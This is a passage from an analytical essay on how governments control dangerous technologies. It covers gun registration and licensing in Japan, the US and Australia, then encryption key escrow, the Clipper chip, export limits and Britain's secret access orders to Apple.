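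Japan's strict modern gun laws have a different origin. Enomoto traces them to 1945, when the Allied occupation ordered the government to disarm the population. By the end of March 1946 the authorities had confiscated about 396,000 rifles, 384,000 hunting guns and 898,000 swords. Before the occupation, civilians could own hunting guns fairly freely and military-style guns with a licence.

### The American machine-gun register

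The National Firearms Act of 1934 was the US Congress's first major attempt to regulate guns. In a 2025 court filing quoted by three gun-control groups, Everytown, Brady and Giffords (2026), the Justice Department explained that Congress was responding to armed crime and targeted dangerous weapons that criminals could easily hide. The Act covers machine guns, silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and "destructive devices" such as grenades. Early drafts also included ordinary pistols, but Congress dropped them.

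A maker must register each weapon by the end of the next business day. A private buyer sends in fingerprints and a photograph, pays a tax, and waits while the government checks for a disqualifying record. The seller can hand over the weapon only after the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) approves the transfer and changes the name on the register.

The federal tax on machine guns was $200 in 1934, about the price of a Thompson submachine gun and nearly $5,000 in today's money. Congress never adjusted it for inflation, so the main financial deterrent slowly disappeared. In 1968 the Supreme Court weakened the register too, ruling that the government could not punish people for failing to register illegal weapons if registering meant confessing to a crime. Congress rewrote the law that year and offered a month-long amnesty.

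In 1986 Congress banned civilians from owning any machine gun that was not lawfully registered by 19 May of that year. The number that private buyers can legally trade has therefore been fixed for forty years, apart from losses. ATF put that number at about 176,000 in 2016. The whole register held 741,146 machine guns in May 2021, including those that only police forces, manufacturers and dealers may hold.

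An M16 rifle that a civilian could buy for around $1,000 in the mid-1980s now often sells for $30,000 or more. These are dealers' and auction prices, and there is no official series. Inflation alone would have raised the price to about $3,000, so the real price has risen roughly tenfold. Existing owners received a windfall that they would lose if Congress reopened the register, so they have the same kind of stake in the restriction that London's stationers had in theirs.

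Registered machine guns are rarely involved in crime. Writers on the subject usually cite two homicides since 1934, one of them by an Ohio police officer in 1988, but no agency keeps an official tally. In their *Comments to Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Attorneys General of Illinois, Massachusetts and 15 other states note that ATF's main tables for 1.9 million guns traced after crimes in 2017–2021 have no category for machine guns. This is weak evidence that machine guns are rare in crime, and the same letter reports 129 traced in Illinois in 2023 alone. But illegally made or imported weapons, which nobody could have registered, account for the great majority of such cases.

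It is hard to separate the effects of vetting and price on this record, since someone who can spend $30,000 on a rifle is unlikely to use it in a robbery. But machine guns were much cheaper before 1986, and ATF's director still told Congress in the mid-1980s that crime with registered ones was too rare to be a law-enforcement problem. This is some evidence that registration and vetting were already working and that the freeze added less safety than its supporters assume.

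Some machine guns leak from authorized holders. Of the machine guns that police recovered in crimes between 2019 and 2023, ATF traced 208 to law-enforcement agencies. Licensed dealers and manufacturers also reported 59 stolen between 2017 and 2021.

### Conversion devices and home-made guns

The larger problem is that people can now get automatic fire without a registered machine gun. A semi-automatic gun fires one shot per trigger pull, but a small part called a conversion device can make it fire continuously. Federal law treats the device as a machine gun even when it is unattached. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms Updates and New Analysis* counts these devices together with home-made guns, which usually have no serial number and which the press calls "ghost guns". The figures cover suspected items that police recovered and reported for tracing.

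| Year | Home-made guns and devices | Conversion devices among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | not given |
| 2018 | 2,648 | not given |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 |

ATF acknowledges that part of the growth comes from police learning what to look for. Other police forces never report what they find, so the true numbers are probably higher. Everytown cites an earlier ATF count of 5,454 conversion devices for 2017–2021, which is hard to reconcile with the table, although both counts show a sharp rise. Home-made guns are still a small part of American gun crime. According to the Justice Department, police made nearly 1.3 million trace requests in 2022 and 2023, and home-made items made up about 4% of that number.

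The Trace (2025), a news outlet that covers guns, reported that the total for 2023 was the highest on record. That total includes conversion devices, which almost doubled from 2022 to 2023, while other home-made items fell 11%, from about 24,300 to 21,700.

A rule that ATF introduced in August 2022 may have contributed to the drop. Many home-made guns began as kits, which companies sold without background checks because the parts did not yet form a working gun. The rule treated some kits as firearms, so sellers had to get a licence, add serial numbers and run background checks on buyers. The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that at least some kits clearly fit the legal definition of a firearm, which was enough to defeat a challenge to the rule as a whole. The Court left open whether less complete products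 also count.

The ruling restored control over kit sellers. It does little about 3D-printed guns and conversion devices, because there may be no seller to regulate. In 2021 investigators in Wisconsin seized a working plastic pistol that an airport metal detector did not detect, the first such seizure ATF has recorded. At least 17 states had passed laws on homemade guns by early 2025. These laws let police charge people they catch, but someone with a 3D printer can start making guns without anyone's approval.

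### Changes to federal law in 2025 and 2026

Other legal changes have loosened the controls. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Garland v. Cargill* that bump stocks, which let a shooter fire a semi-automatic rifle very quickly, are not machine guns under the 1934 Act. In May 2025 the Justice Department settled a case against a maker of forced-reset triggers, which also speed up firing, and let the company sell them again. Buyers of these products can get close to automatic fire without registering them as machine guns.

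Congress then cut the $200 tax to zero for silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and a group of unusual guns that the Act calls "any other weapons", but not for machine guns (ATF, *Firearms Publications*). The change took effect on 1 January 2026, and owners filed about 150,000 applications that day. Registration, fingerprinting and government approval remained, according to American Rifleman's *150,000 NFA Applications Filed On Day 1* (2026). ATF (2026) reports that people had submitted about 2.5 million forms that year by early November, compared with ATF's total of 1.4 million applications for all of fiscal 2025. The register now lists nearly 7.5 million silencers and 1.3 million short-barrelled rifles, up from 533,000 such rifles in 2021.

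So many applications are hard to check carefully. According to Smoking Gun, a website that campaigns against the gun industry, one man registered a potato as a silencer in January 2026.

Removing the tax also creates a constitutional problem. In 1937 the Supreme Court upheld the Act as a use of Congress's power to tax. Gun-rights groups sued in 2025, arguing that Congress cannot justify a registration system as part of a tax that no longer exists. If courts accept this argument, the register could lose most of its entries, although the 1986 machine-gun ban is a separate law.

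ATF has proposed further changes, including one in July 2026 about weapons that companies make for the government but do not deliver. Companies must now destroy or export these weapons unless ATF grants an exception. The proposal would let companies register and sell them, and ATF expects this to earn makers of destructive devices $611.3 million a year. The attorneys general of the 17 states object that companies would have a reason to make too many. The 1986 law would still stop private buyers from getting any machine guns among them, but the other weapons would remain in storage or circulation, where somebody could steal them.

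### Does licensing work for ordinary guns?

Machine guns were always rare, so their register cannot show how licensing would affect the pistols that Americans use in most gun homicides. Federal law requires a background check only when a licensed dealer makes the sale. Some states also require buyers to get a permit to purchase, usually by applying to the police, before they buy from any seller.

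Connecticut introduced such a permit in October 1995, with a safety course and a minimum age of 21. In *Association Between Connecticut's Permit-to-Purchase Handgun Law and Homicides*, Kara Rudolph and colleagues (2015) estimated the law's effect by comparing Connecticut with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other states that matched Connecticut's record of gun homicides before the law. Over ten years, gun homicides were 40% lower than the comparison predicted, while other homicides showed no such drop, as one would expect if the law caused the change.

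Missouri did the opposite of Connecticut and repealed its permit law in 2007. Alexander McCourt and colleagues (2020) studied both states over a longer period in *Purchaser Licensing, Point-of-Sale Background Check Laws, and Firearm Homicide and Suicide*. They estimated that gun homicides fell by 28% and gun suicides by 33% in Connecticut, while in Missouri gun homicides rose by 47% and gun suicides by 24%. Laws in Maryland and Pennsylvania that extended background checks without requiring a permit showed no clear benefit. Having to apply for a permit in person may deter people who buy guns for criminals.

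Critics such as the economist John Lott object that the artificial Connecticut consisted mostly of Rhode Island, a small state where a few killings can change the rate, and that the estimated effect shrinks when the study period goes beyond 2005. The drop from 40% to 28% in the later study partly supports this objection. Missouri's homicide rate was also rising before the repeal, and the later years include the unrest that followed a police shooting in Ferguson in 2014. Most of these estimates come from researchers connected with a single university, Johns Hopkins. Permits probably do save lives, since the results from two opposite changes in the law support the same conclusion, but the evidence doesn't justify a precise percentage.

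Australia made a much larger change. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in April 1996, its governments banned most civilian ownership of semi-automatic rifles and shotguns. They required a licence and a "genuine reason" for every other gun, did not accept self-defence as one, and registered all guns. They also bought back about 650,000 guns, perhaps a fifth of the national total.

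In *Australia's 1996 Gun Law Reforms*, Simon Chapman and colleagues (2006) counted 13 shootings with at least five victims killed in the 18 years before the reforms and none in the following ten and a half. The old rate implies about 7.6 in that time. If such shootings happened independently, the chance of none would be e^(−7.6), or about 1 in 2,000. But they may not be independent, because killers copy one another. New Zealand kept semi-automatic rifles legal and also went more than twenty years without a comparable shooting, until a man used such rifles to kill 51 people in Christchurch in 2019.

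The evidence on everyday deaths is less clear. Gun deaths were already falling by 3% a year before 1996 and fell by about 5% a year afterwards. In a 2016 follow-up, Chapman and colleagues found that suicides and homicides without guns had also begun to fall faster, and concluded that they could not attribute the change to the laws. *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?* (2010), by Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill, compared states by how many guns per person they had handed in. It estimated that the buyback cut gun suicides by almost 80%, with a similar but much less certain effect on gun homicides. Removing a fifth of the guns seems unlikely to have done that much on its own. *Gun Laws and Sudden Death* (2007), by Jeanine Baker and Samara McPhedran, who both had ties to shooting organisations, found no effect on gun homicides.

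Licensing did not prevent every later attack. In December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at a Jewish festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney, and the older gunman had a firearms licence. The ban on rapid-fire guns probably limits how many people one attacker can kill, which would explain why the Australian evidence is strongest for mass shootings.

### Armed citizens as a check on the state

Many defenders of private gun ownership accept that it leads to some deaths but argue that it protects people from their own government. In *Federalist No. 46* (1788), James Madison estimated that the United States could support an army of at most 25,000 or 30,000 soldiers, who would face nearly half a million armed citizens organised by their states. Armed citizens can deter oppression without being certain of winning, as long as they make it difficult enough that a government decides against it. Judge Alex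 Kozinski, dissenting in a 2003 case, called the right to bear arms a "doomsday provision" for when elections and courts have failed. He admitted that this might be very unlikely, but thought a free people could make the mistake of being unprepared only once.

American law fits this argument poorly because it restricts the weapons that would be most useful against an army. The Supreme Court acknowledged the problem in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008). It held that people have a right to guns in common use for lawful purposes, and accepted that the government might therefore ban M16s even if a modern militia would need them. This reasoning is somewhat circular for machine guns, which are uncommon partly because Congress stopped civilians from buying new ones.

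Critics of the idea that guns protect a population from its government usually reply that rifles cannot stop tanks and aircraft. Supporters point to Vietnam and Afghanistan, where lightly armed fighters outlasted the United States. But those fighters had foreign help and safe territory across a border, and the American army could go home, while a government fighting its own citizens cannot. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. About 53% of the mostly non-violent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Rebels may take up arms mainly where peaceful protest is hopeless, which would make violence look less effective than it is. Even so, the figures give little support to the idea that guns are a population's best defence.

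Private guns can also serve oppression. In Wilmington, North Carolina, in 1898, white citizens who were better armed and better organised than their opponents overthrew an elected local government and killed many of their Black neighbours.

The argument is stronger against gun registers than in favour of guns. A future government could use a list of gun owners to decide whom to disarm. In *Gun Control in the Third Reich* (2013), the lawyer Stephen Halbrook argues that the Nazis used records from the democratic Weimar period to take weapons from Jews and political opponents. Critics reply that German Jews were less than 1% of the population and could not have stopped the regime with pistols. That is surely correct, but it does not show that the register was harmless.

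Tokugawa Japan offers some evidence of mutual restraint. Enomoto describes an informal understanding that lords and protesting peasants would not shoot at each other. Protesters brought guns but fired them only as signals. In the mid-eighteenth century the shogunate generally forbade lords to use guns against peasants unless the peasants had used them. This looks like deterrence, although the historians Enomoto cites put more weight on the lords' fear of losing legitimacy. Peasants had fought with guns in the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, when a government force of about 120,000 killed nearly all of an estimated 37,000 rebels and family members. Village guns may have made later lords more careful, but they never gave peasants a say in who ruled them.

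## Encryption with a spare key for the government

Encryption hides messages without hurting anyone, unlike guns, which give people some protection against a government because they can hurt its soldiers. It works equally well against thieves, foreign spies and detectives, so governments have worried less about who has it than about whether they can still read the messages. In 1993 the United States offered the public strong encryption on the condition that government agencies kept a copy of the keys. Under this arrangement, known as *key escrow*, police with a court order could decrypt messages.

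### Encryption before and after 1976

Encryption scrambles a message using a mathematical recipe (a cipher) and a secret number (a key). Someone with the key can reverse the scrambling, but anyone else has to find a weakness in the cipher or try every possible key. Each extra bit (a binary digit, 0 or 1) in the key doubles the number of possible keys, so an 80-bit key has 2^80 possible values, or about a million billion billion.

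Until the 1970s, the sender and receiver of an encrypted message needed the same key, and somebody had to deliver it secretly in advance. A group of n people needs n(n − 1)/2 keys for every pair to have its own, or 499,500 keys for a thousand people. Armies and foreign ministries could pay for couriers and code machines, but few others could. Governments also employed most of the people who understood ciphers and classified their work.

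In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key while other people listen. In an example with small numbers, Alice and Bob openly choose 23 and 5. Alice secretly picks 6, divides 5^6 by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 8. Bob secretly picks 3, does the same with 5^3 and sends Alice 10. Alice then raises 10 to the power of 6, and Bob raises 8 to the power of 3. Each divides the result by 23 and gets a remainder of 6, which is their key. An eavesdropper who saw 23, 5, 8 and 10 could work out the secret numbers by trial, but nobody knows how to do that on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

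A year later three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA, in which each person publishes one key for locking messages and keeps another for unlocking them. These methods, called *public-key cryptography*, removed the need for couriers, and anyone with enough mathematics could use them. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had already discovered the same methods, but the agency kept them secret until 1997. That secrecy gave governments a head start of about six years at most.

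The best remaining way to control encryption was through the companies that made and sold it. American firms could sell strong encryption at home, but to export it they needed a licence under the same rules that covered weapons such as rocket launchers. Jarvis and Martin point out in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that many firms made only one version of each product, so export limits often weakened what Americans bought too.

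### The Clipper chip

In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a box that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls to anyone else who had one. The US government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Blaze, then a young security researcher at AT&T, describes the government's response in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, hurriedly designed a replacement chip. The government persuaded AT&T to use it by agreeing to buy many of the new boxes, and AT&T recalled the old ones.

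The government announced the chip, called Clipper, in April 1993. Manufacturers could export products that contained it, which was its main attraction for them. An encrypted call and a wiretap on it were supposed to work as follows:

1. The two boxes agreed on an 80-bit session key for that call only.
2. Each chip sent a 128-bit "law enforcement access field". This held the chip's 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit session key encrypted with a permanent key unique to that chip, and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors or tampering. The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared.
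3. The chips encrypted the conversation with Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher, using the session key.
4. Police with a court order recorded the field and the conversation, then used the family key to read the serial number.
5. They sent the number to two escrow agencies, and each returned one share of the chip's permanent key. By combining the shares, the police could recover the session key and decrypt the call.

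Each share was useless without the other. Suppose the chip's key is 1011. One agency holds a random string, such as 0110, and the other holds the key with a bit flipped wherever the random string has a 1, which gives 1101. Each string alone looks random, but combining them recovers the key. Bostrom proposes a similar safeguard for his surveillance system. Clipper's two agencies were not truly independent, however, since they belonged to the Commerce and Treasury departments and so answered to the same president. Because the chip's key was permanent, police who obtained it for one call could also decrypt any other calls they had recorded from that chip.

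### A checksum with 65,536 values

A user who wanted strong encryption without the police access could try to send a false access field. To prevent this, a Clipper chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a valid field from the other end. But the receiving chip did not have the other chip's permanent key, so it could check only the field's checksum and could not verify that the encrypted session key inside was genuine.

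The NSA gave Blaze samples of Tessera, a computer card with a related chip, and let him publish what he found. The card rejected a field left over from an earlier session key, and it rejected a field if he changed any single bit. But a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so about one random field in 65,536 would pass. A user could keep feeding random fields to his own chip until it accepted one, then send that field to an ordinary Clipper device, which would accept it too. Police who opened the field would find gibberish instead of the session key.

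In his 1994 paper on the flaw, Blaze estimated that the search would take about 42 minutes on average with the card, which is too slow for starting a phone call but fast enough for an email. A 32-bit checksum would have fixed the flaw by making the same search take about five years at the same speed. But people could still have encrypted a message with other software before the chip received it, and no law required anyone to buy the chip.

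### Free software and free speech

Other encryption software was already available. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that used public-key cryptography, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. US Customs began investigating its export in 1993, two months before the Clipper announcement. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason.

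The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the export rules. The government allowed the export of hash functions, which are used to check whether data has changed, so he wrote a short program called Snuffle that turned a hash function into a cipher. He spent several years trying to get permission to export it, then sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. She later ruled that the export licences were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they required people to get official permission before publishing, as England's printers had to until 1695.

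President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's, and Patel ruled against the Commerce Department's rules as well. A judge in Washington had meanwhile dismissed a similar case brought by Phil Karn. The State Department had refused to let Karn export a disk of code from a book that was already on sale abroad. An appeals court panel sided with Bernstein in 1999, but the court then agreed to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, so the Supreme Court never settled the question.

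The NSA seems to have worried little about people like Zimmermann and Bernstein. PGP was so hard to use that few people outside technical circles adopted it. Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's top lawyer, told Jarvis and Martin that the agency would gladly have let small developers write whatever they liked if no company earning over $10 million a year had sold encryption. It expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit. The agency mainly wanted to keep strong encryption out of products that ordinary people would use without thinking about it.

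### Why key escrow failed

Clipper sold badly, partly because AT&T's new boxes cost over $1,000 each while ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to encrypt data in software. AT&T was the only company that released a full product based on the system. Criminals had the least reason to buy one, because the government had announced that it could listen. A classified FBI report in 1992 had recommended banning encryption that police could not read, but Congress never passed such a ban.

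Many people also distrusted the government that would hold the keys. Zimmermann's 1996 warning to the Senate clearly illustrates the danger of having few holders. He said voters might one day elect very bad people, who could use such a system to watch everyone who opposed them, and that "it could very well be the last government we ever elect."

The policy outlasted Clipper's commercial failure. In July 1996 the White House relaunched it as "key recovery", under which trusted private firms would hold the keys. Officials gave up on this plan in late 1997 according to Jarvis and Martin, or in 2000 according to other accounts. The policy survived Blaze's discovery by at least three years, so the discovery cannot have been decisive by itself.

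Jarvis and Martin conclude that the software industry's fear of losing foreign sales was decisive. They approached 55 people involved in the dispute and interviewed 11 of them in early 2021. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the White House's encryption committee, called industry "the biggest factor". Dorothy Denning, an academic who had publicly supported Clipper, also thought industry had perhaps played the largest role. The companies could cite a 1993 survey by a software trade association that counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it. After that, American firms had little hope that foreign customers would accept key escrow.

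There are good reasons to doubt parts of this explanation. The eleven people were a small, self-selected sample recalling events from 25 years earlier, and some had lobbied for the industry. One of the two former NSA officials in the group disagreed, and credited the court rulings and public anger. Baker, the other, thought industry had made the difference but said nobody had examined its sales argument closely. For example, he suggested that a company could have left the keys to products sold in Turkey with the Turkish authorities.

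Many firms also cooperated after October 1996, when the government allowed companies to export somewhat stronger encryption if they promised to develop key recovery. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to work on it, and the membership later passed fifty. *Influencing Software Usage*, a paper from 1998, notes that some firms had decided that supporting key recovery made more commercial sense than going without an export licence. Jim Bidzos, who ran the encryption company RSA Data Security, joined the alliance but kept attacking the policy in the press.

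Lost foreign sales probably explain why the White House gave up, but not why so few Americans wanted the chip. The lost sales are also hard to separate from distrust, because foreign customers objected mainly to the US government being able to read their messages. Civil liberties groups had been making much the same objection since 1993, but officials found it harder to dismiss when the software industry presented it as lost exports.

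### The technical case against spare keys

In 2014 and 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, and Britain's prime minister, David Cameron, again called for guaranteed access. Fifteen computer scientists and security specialists replied with *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), which argues that any such system would make everyone less secure, for three main reasons.

One problem with giving the government a spare key is that it would undo recent improvements in encryption. Many services now use forward secrecy, making a new key for each exchange and destroying it afterwards, so a thief who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. For police to read a year of old messages, someone must keep a means of unlocking them, and a thief could steal it. The same temporary key is often also used to check that nobody has altered a message, so anyone who obtained it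 from the escrow agent (the holder of the spare keys) could forge messages as well as read them.

The second reason is complexity. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to build and test access features, which would usually have to operate in secret. The third is that the keys would become a very valuable target. Clipper's designers split each key between two agencies, but Abelson and colleagues argue that modern police forces want access too quickly for split keys to be practical.

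They also raise a problem of jurisdiction. If a British company's messaging app has users in China, must the company give the Chinese police access? Would German companies buy a product that the FBI could open? An escrow system for one country would not cover travellers or foreign products, and a worldwide one would require governments that spy on each other to agree on who holds the keys.

Comey had made the case for access in 2014. He said he wanted a "front door", with clear rules and court orders, and that it made more sense to design access in from the start than to improvise it later. The British government makes a similar argument today, that a judge can authorise police to search a suspect's home or open a parcel, and a phone should be no different. But built-in access would require companies to keep a way into every phone, while a warrant to search one house doesn't require builders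 to keep keys to every house.

A better argument for access is that companies already guard similar secrets. Apple and Google hold the keys used to sign software updates so that phones will accept them, and a thief with one of those keys could do enormous damage. But a company can lock a signing key away and use it only for its own releases. An access key would have to serve thousands of police forces, so many more people could misuse it or be tricked into misusing it.

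Some designs try to avoid a central store of keys. *Seldom (2024)*, a proposal for an anonymity network, describes one in which police could unlock a storage device only after holding it for hours or days. This would rule out secret mass surveillance, but police could not use it to listen to a call in progress. The forward-secrecy objection is weaker for stored data, because the owner must be able to read it later anyway. Abelson and colleagues acknowledge that many employers already keep spare keys to their staff's devices. Their case is strongest against a general requirement to make messages readable. They do not estimate how often thieves would get the keys.

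### Intruders and access points

Intruders have several times used access that engineers built for the authorities. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people tapped the phones of about 100 senior Greek officials, including the prime minister, through the lawful-interception feature of a Vodafone switch. When the NSA tested American telephone switches with built-in wiretapping, it found security problems in every one, according to Abelson and colleagues.

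Dual_EC_DRBG is a closer match to a spare key. It is a method of generating the random numbers from which software makes encryption keys. Whoever chose two of its constants could secretly know how they were related and use that to predict the output. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, appeared to confirm that the NSA had planted this weakness in an official standard. Two years later Juniper Networks discovered unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers found that intruders had replaced one of the constants with their own, which let them decrypt customers' traffic without needing the NSA's secret.

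The largest known case involved American telephone companies. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), requires these companies to build their networks so that police can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024 investigators found that a Chinese hacking group, which Microsoft named Salt Typhoon, had broken into many of them, including AT&T and Verizon. The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed in a joint statement that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information that police had requested under court orders. Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with 'much broader' aims, officials say* (2024) reported around 80 affected companies in the US and abroad and about 150 high-value targets.

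EPIC (2025), an American privacy group, wrote that the hackers got in by exploiting the wiretap systems, but the evidence for this is weaker than is often claimed. A senior FBI official told reporters that the wiretap systems were not necessarily the way in. In two of the companies, the hackers had explored other parts of the network before moving to the wiretap equipment. The official also said that wiretaps were only one of several targets. Poor security elsewhere in the networks, including a lack of logs that would have shown what the hackers were doing, explains much of the damage.

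Salt Typhoon therefore supports the argument that access systems attract spies, and that companies and governments struggle to protect them. It does not show that the networks would have been safe without CALEA, because telephone companies keep call records for billing and the hackers could probably have taken those anyway. But the list of people American police are watching exists because of the wiretap systems, and it is especially valuable to a foreign intelligence service. During the investigation, the FBI recommended that Americans use end-to-end encrypted messaging, in which only the sender and receiver hold the keys, although its directors had complained about such encryption for a decade.

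The networks are still poorly protected. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, has withdrawn the security rules it adopted after the attack. *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a bill that would replace those rules with voluntary standards and independent certification.

### Britain's orders to Apple

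Britain has tried to secure access through orders to individual companies. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to carry out warrants. This can include removing encryption the company applied. Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that the notice does not itself authorise surveillance, and that a company needs the home secretary's permission to reveal that it has received one.

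In January 2025 Apple received a notice covering its iCloud storage service. Apple holds the keys to most ordinary iCloud data and can hand the data over under a warrant, so in effect it already keeps a spare key. Customers could remove that spare key by switching on Advanced Data Protection, which keeps the keys only on their own devices. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the notice demanded access to data protected this way for users anywhere in the world.

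Apple did not build the access, and in February 2025 it stopped offering Advanced Data Protection in Britain. It also challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases. Withdrawing the feature could satisfy at most the British part of the demand, since customers elsewhere still had it. The US government objected strongly to the rest. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data.

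Britain issued a second notice that September, this time covering only British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim in October because circumstances had changed. Apple filed a new complaint in July 2026. Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders* reports that it concerns the second notice.

For almost two years the government refused to say whether any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received one. The three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), cited public statements from Washington and newspaper reports that relied on British officials. They found that the government had failed to show how confirmation would harm national security, according to Crane's (2026) summary, *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*. The summary comes from chambers that had barristers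 on both sides. Keenan and Basri call it the first time a British court has confirmed such an order against the government's wishes.

The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. It expects to hold a full hearing in the first half of 2027, partly in secret. British customers who had not already switched on Advanced Data Protection still cannot do so. A government spokesperson said the notice "simply requires" Apple to keep its existing ability to help the police (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

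Much as Abelson and colleagues had predicted about jurisdiction, a demand that reached across borders provoked another government. The dispute also shows that a large company can be a strong control point, since one secret order led Apple to withdraw a security feature from new users in an entire country. But the order makes it no easier to catch a criminal who encrypts files with free software before uploading them, so it mostly affects people who rely on Apple's settings.

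### What police have lost, and what they do instead

Police forces say that encryption hampers investigations of serious crime, including child sexual abuse, but they have published few reliable figures. Some of their past numbers were badly wrong. In 1992 an FBI unit wrongly predicted that within three years at most 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, and perhaps none. The FBI also said that it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 locked phones in 2017, but admitted in 2018 that this count was too high. The *Washington Post* reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

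The federal courts' annual wiretap report gives a better idea of the loss. In 2019 American judges authorised about 3,200 wiretaps in criminal cases, and officials reported that they could not decipher encrypted messages in about 440 of them, or roughly one in seven. The real loss may be larger, because police have little reason to apply for a wiretap on an app they know they cannot read. But an investigation can still succeed when a wiretap fails, since police may have other evidence.

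Investigators also have other ways to get information. Phone companies can tell them who called whom and where a phone was, and cloud companies often hold unencrypted copies of messages. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help unlock the iPhone of a gunman in the San Bernardino, California, attack, then dropped the case after someone else found a way in. Intelligence agencies have wider powers. Snowden's documents described PRISM, a programme that collected data from large American internet companies and had contributed to more than 77,000 intelligence reports.

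The FBI has sold criminals encrypted phones with a spare key. From 2018 it secretly ran ANOM, an encrypted phone service that sent the police a readable copy of every message. About 12,000 devices were in use when the FBI and its foreign partners ended the operation in June 2021, and police arrested more than 800 people. Clipper's critics had asked why criminals would choose encryption that the government could read, but ANOM's customers did not know that the police could read their messages.

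Other proposals would leave the encryption in place but weaken the privacy it provides. In 2018 two GCHQ officials suggested that a company could silently add a police officer to an encrypted chat. In 2021 Apple announced that customers' phones would check photos for known images of child abuse before the photos were encrypted, but it shelved the plan the following year after critics objected. Martin (2026) recalls in *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* that the GCHQ officials also warned about the main alternative, hacking suspects' devices. To hack a phone, the police need a flaw that its manufacturer has not fixed, so they have a reason to keep quiet about flaws that also leave everyone else's phones open to attack. But hacking usually takes effort for each target, which limits how many people the police can watch.

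## Weaker versions for the public in encryption and satellite navigation

Key escrow gives the public strong encryption while allowing the authorities to decrypt it. A government can also keep the strong version of a technology for itself and give everyone else a weaker one, much as AI companies now block some abilities in the public versions of their models. In the 1990s the United States did this openly with exported encryption and with the civilian signal of the Global Positioning System (GPS), its network of navigation satellites. American and West German intelligence had already done so secretly for decades through Crypto AG, a Swiss company whose cipher machines were weaker than its customers believed.

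### The 40-bit limit

In 1994 the State Department usually refused export licences for encryption software with keys longer than 40 bits, though it was more lenient with products that protected financial data (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, *Doomed to Repeat History*, 2015). Firms such as Apple, Microsoft and Lotus either removed encryption from their foreign versions or sold "export-grade" versions with short keys. The rules covered only encryption tools, so an American could legally send an encrypted message to a friend in Paris but not the program for reading it.

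Officials wanted to delay the spread of encryption that would interfere with foreign intelligence. A 40-bit key was meant to stop casual snoops but still let the NSA read messages. Such a key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. A machine that tests a billion keys a second can try them all in about 18 minutes, and on average finds the right one in half that time. The same machine would need up to 2.3 years to find a 56-bit key, the length used in the government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES).

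| Key length | Possible keys | Longest search at a billion keys a second | Longest search on a machine 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes | 1 second |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 2.3 years | 20 hours |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 585 years | 7 months |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^22 years | 10^19 years |

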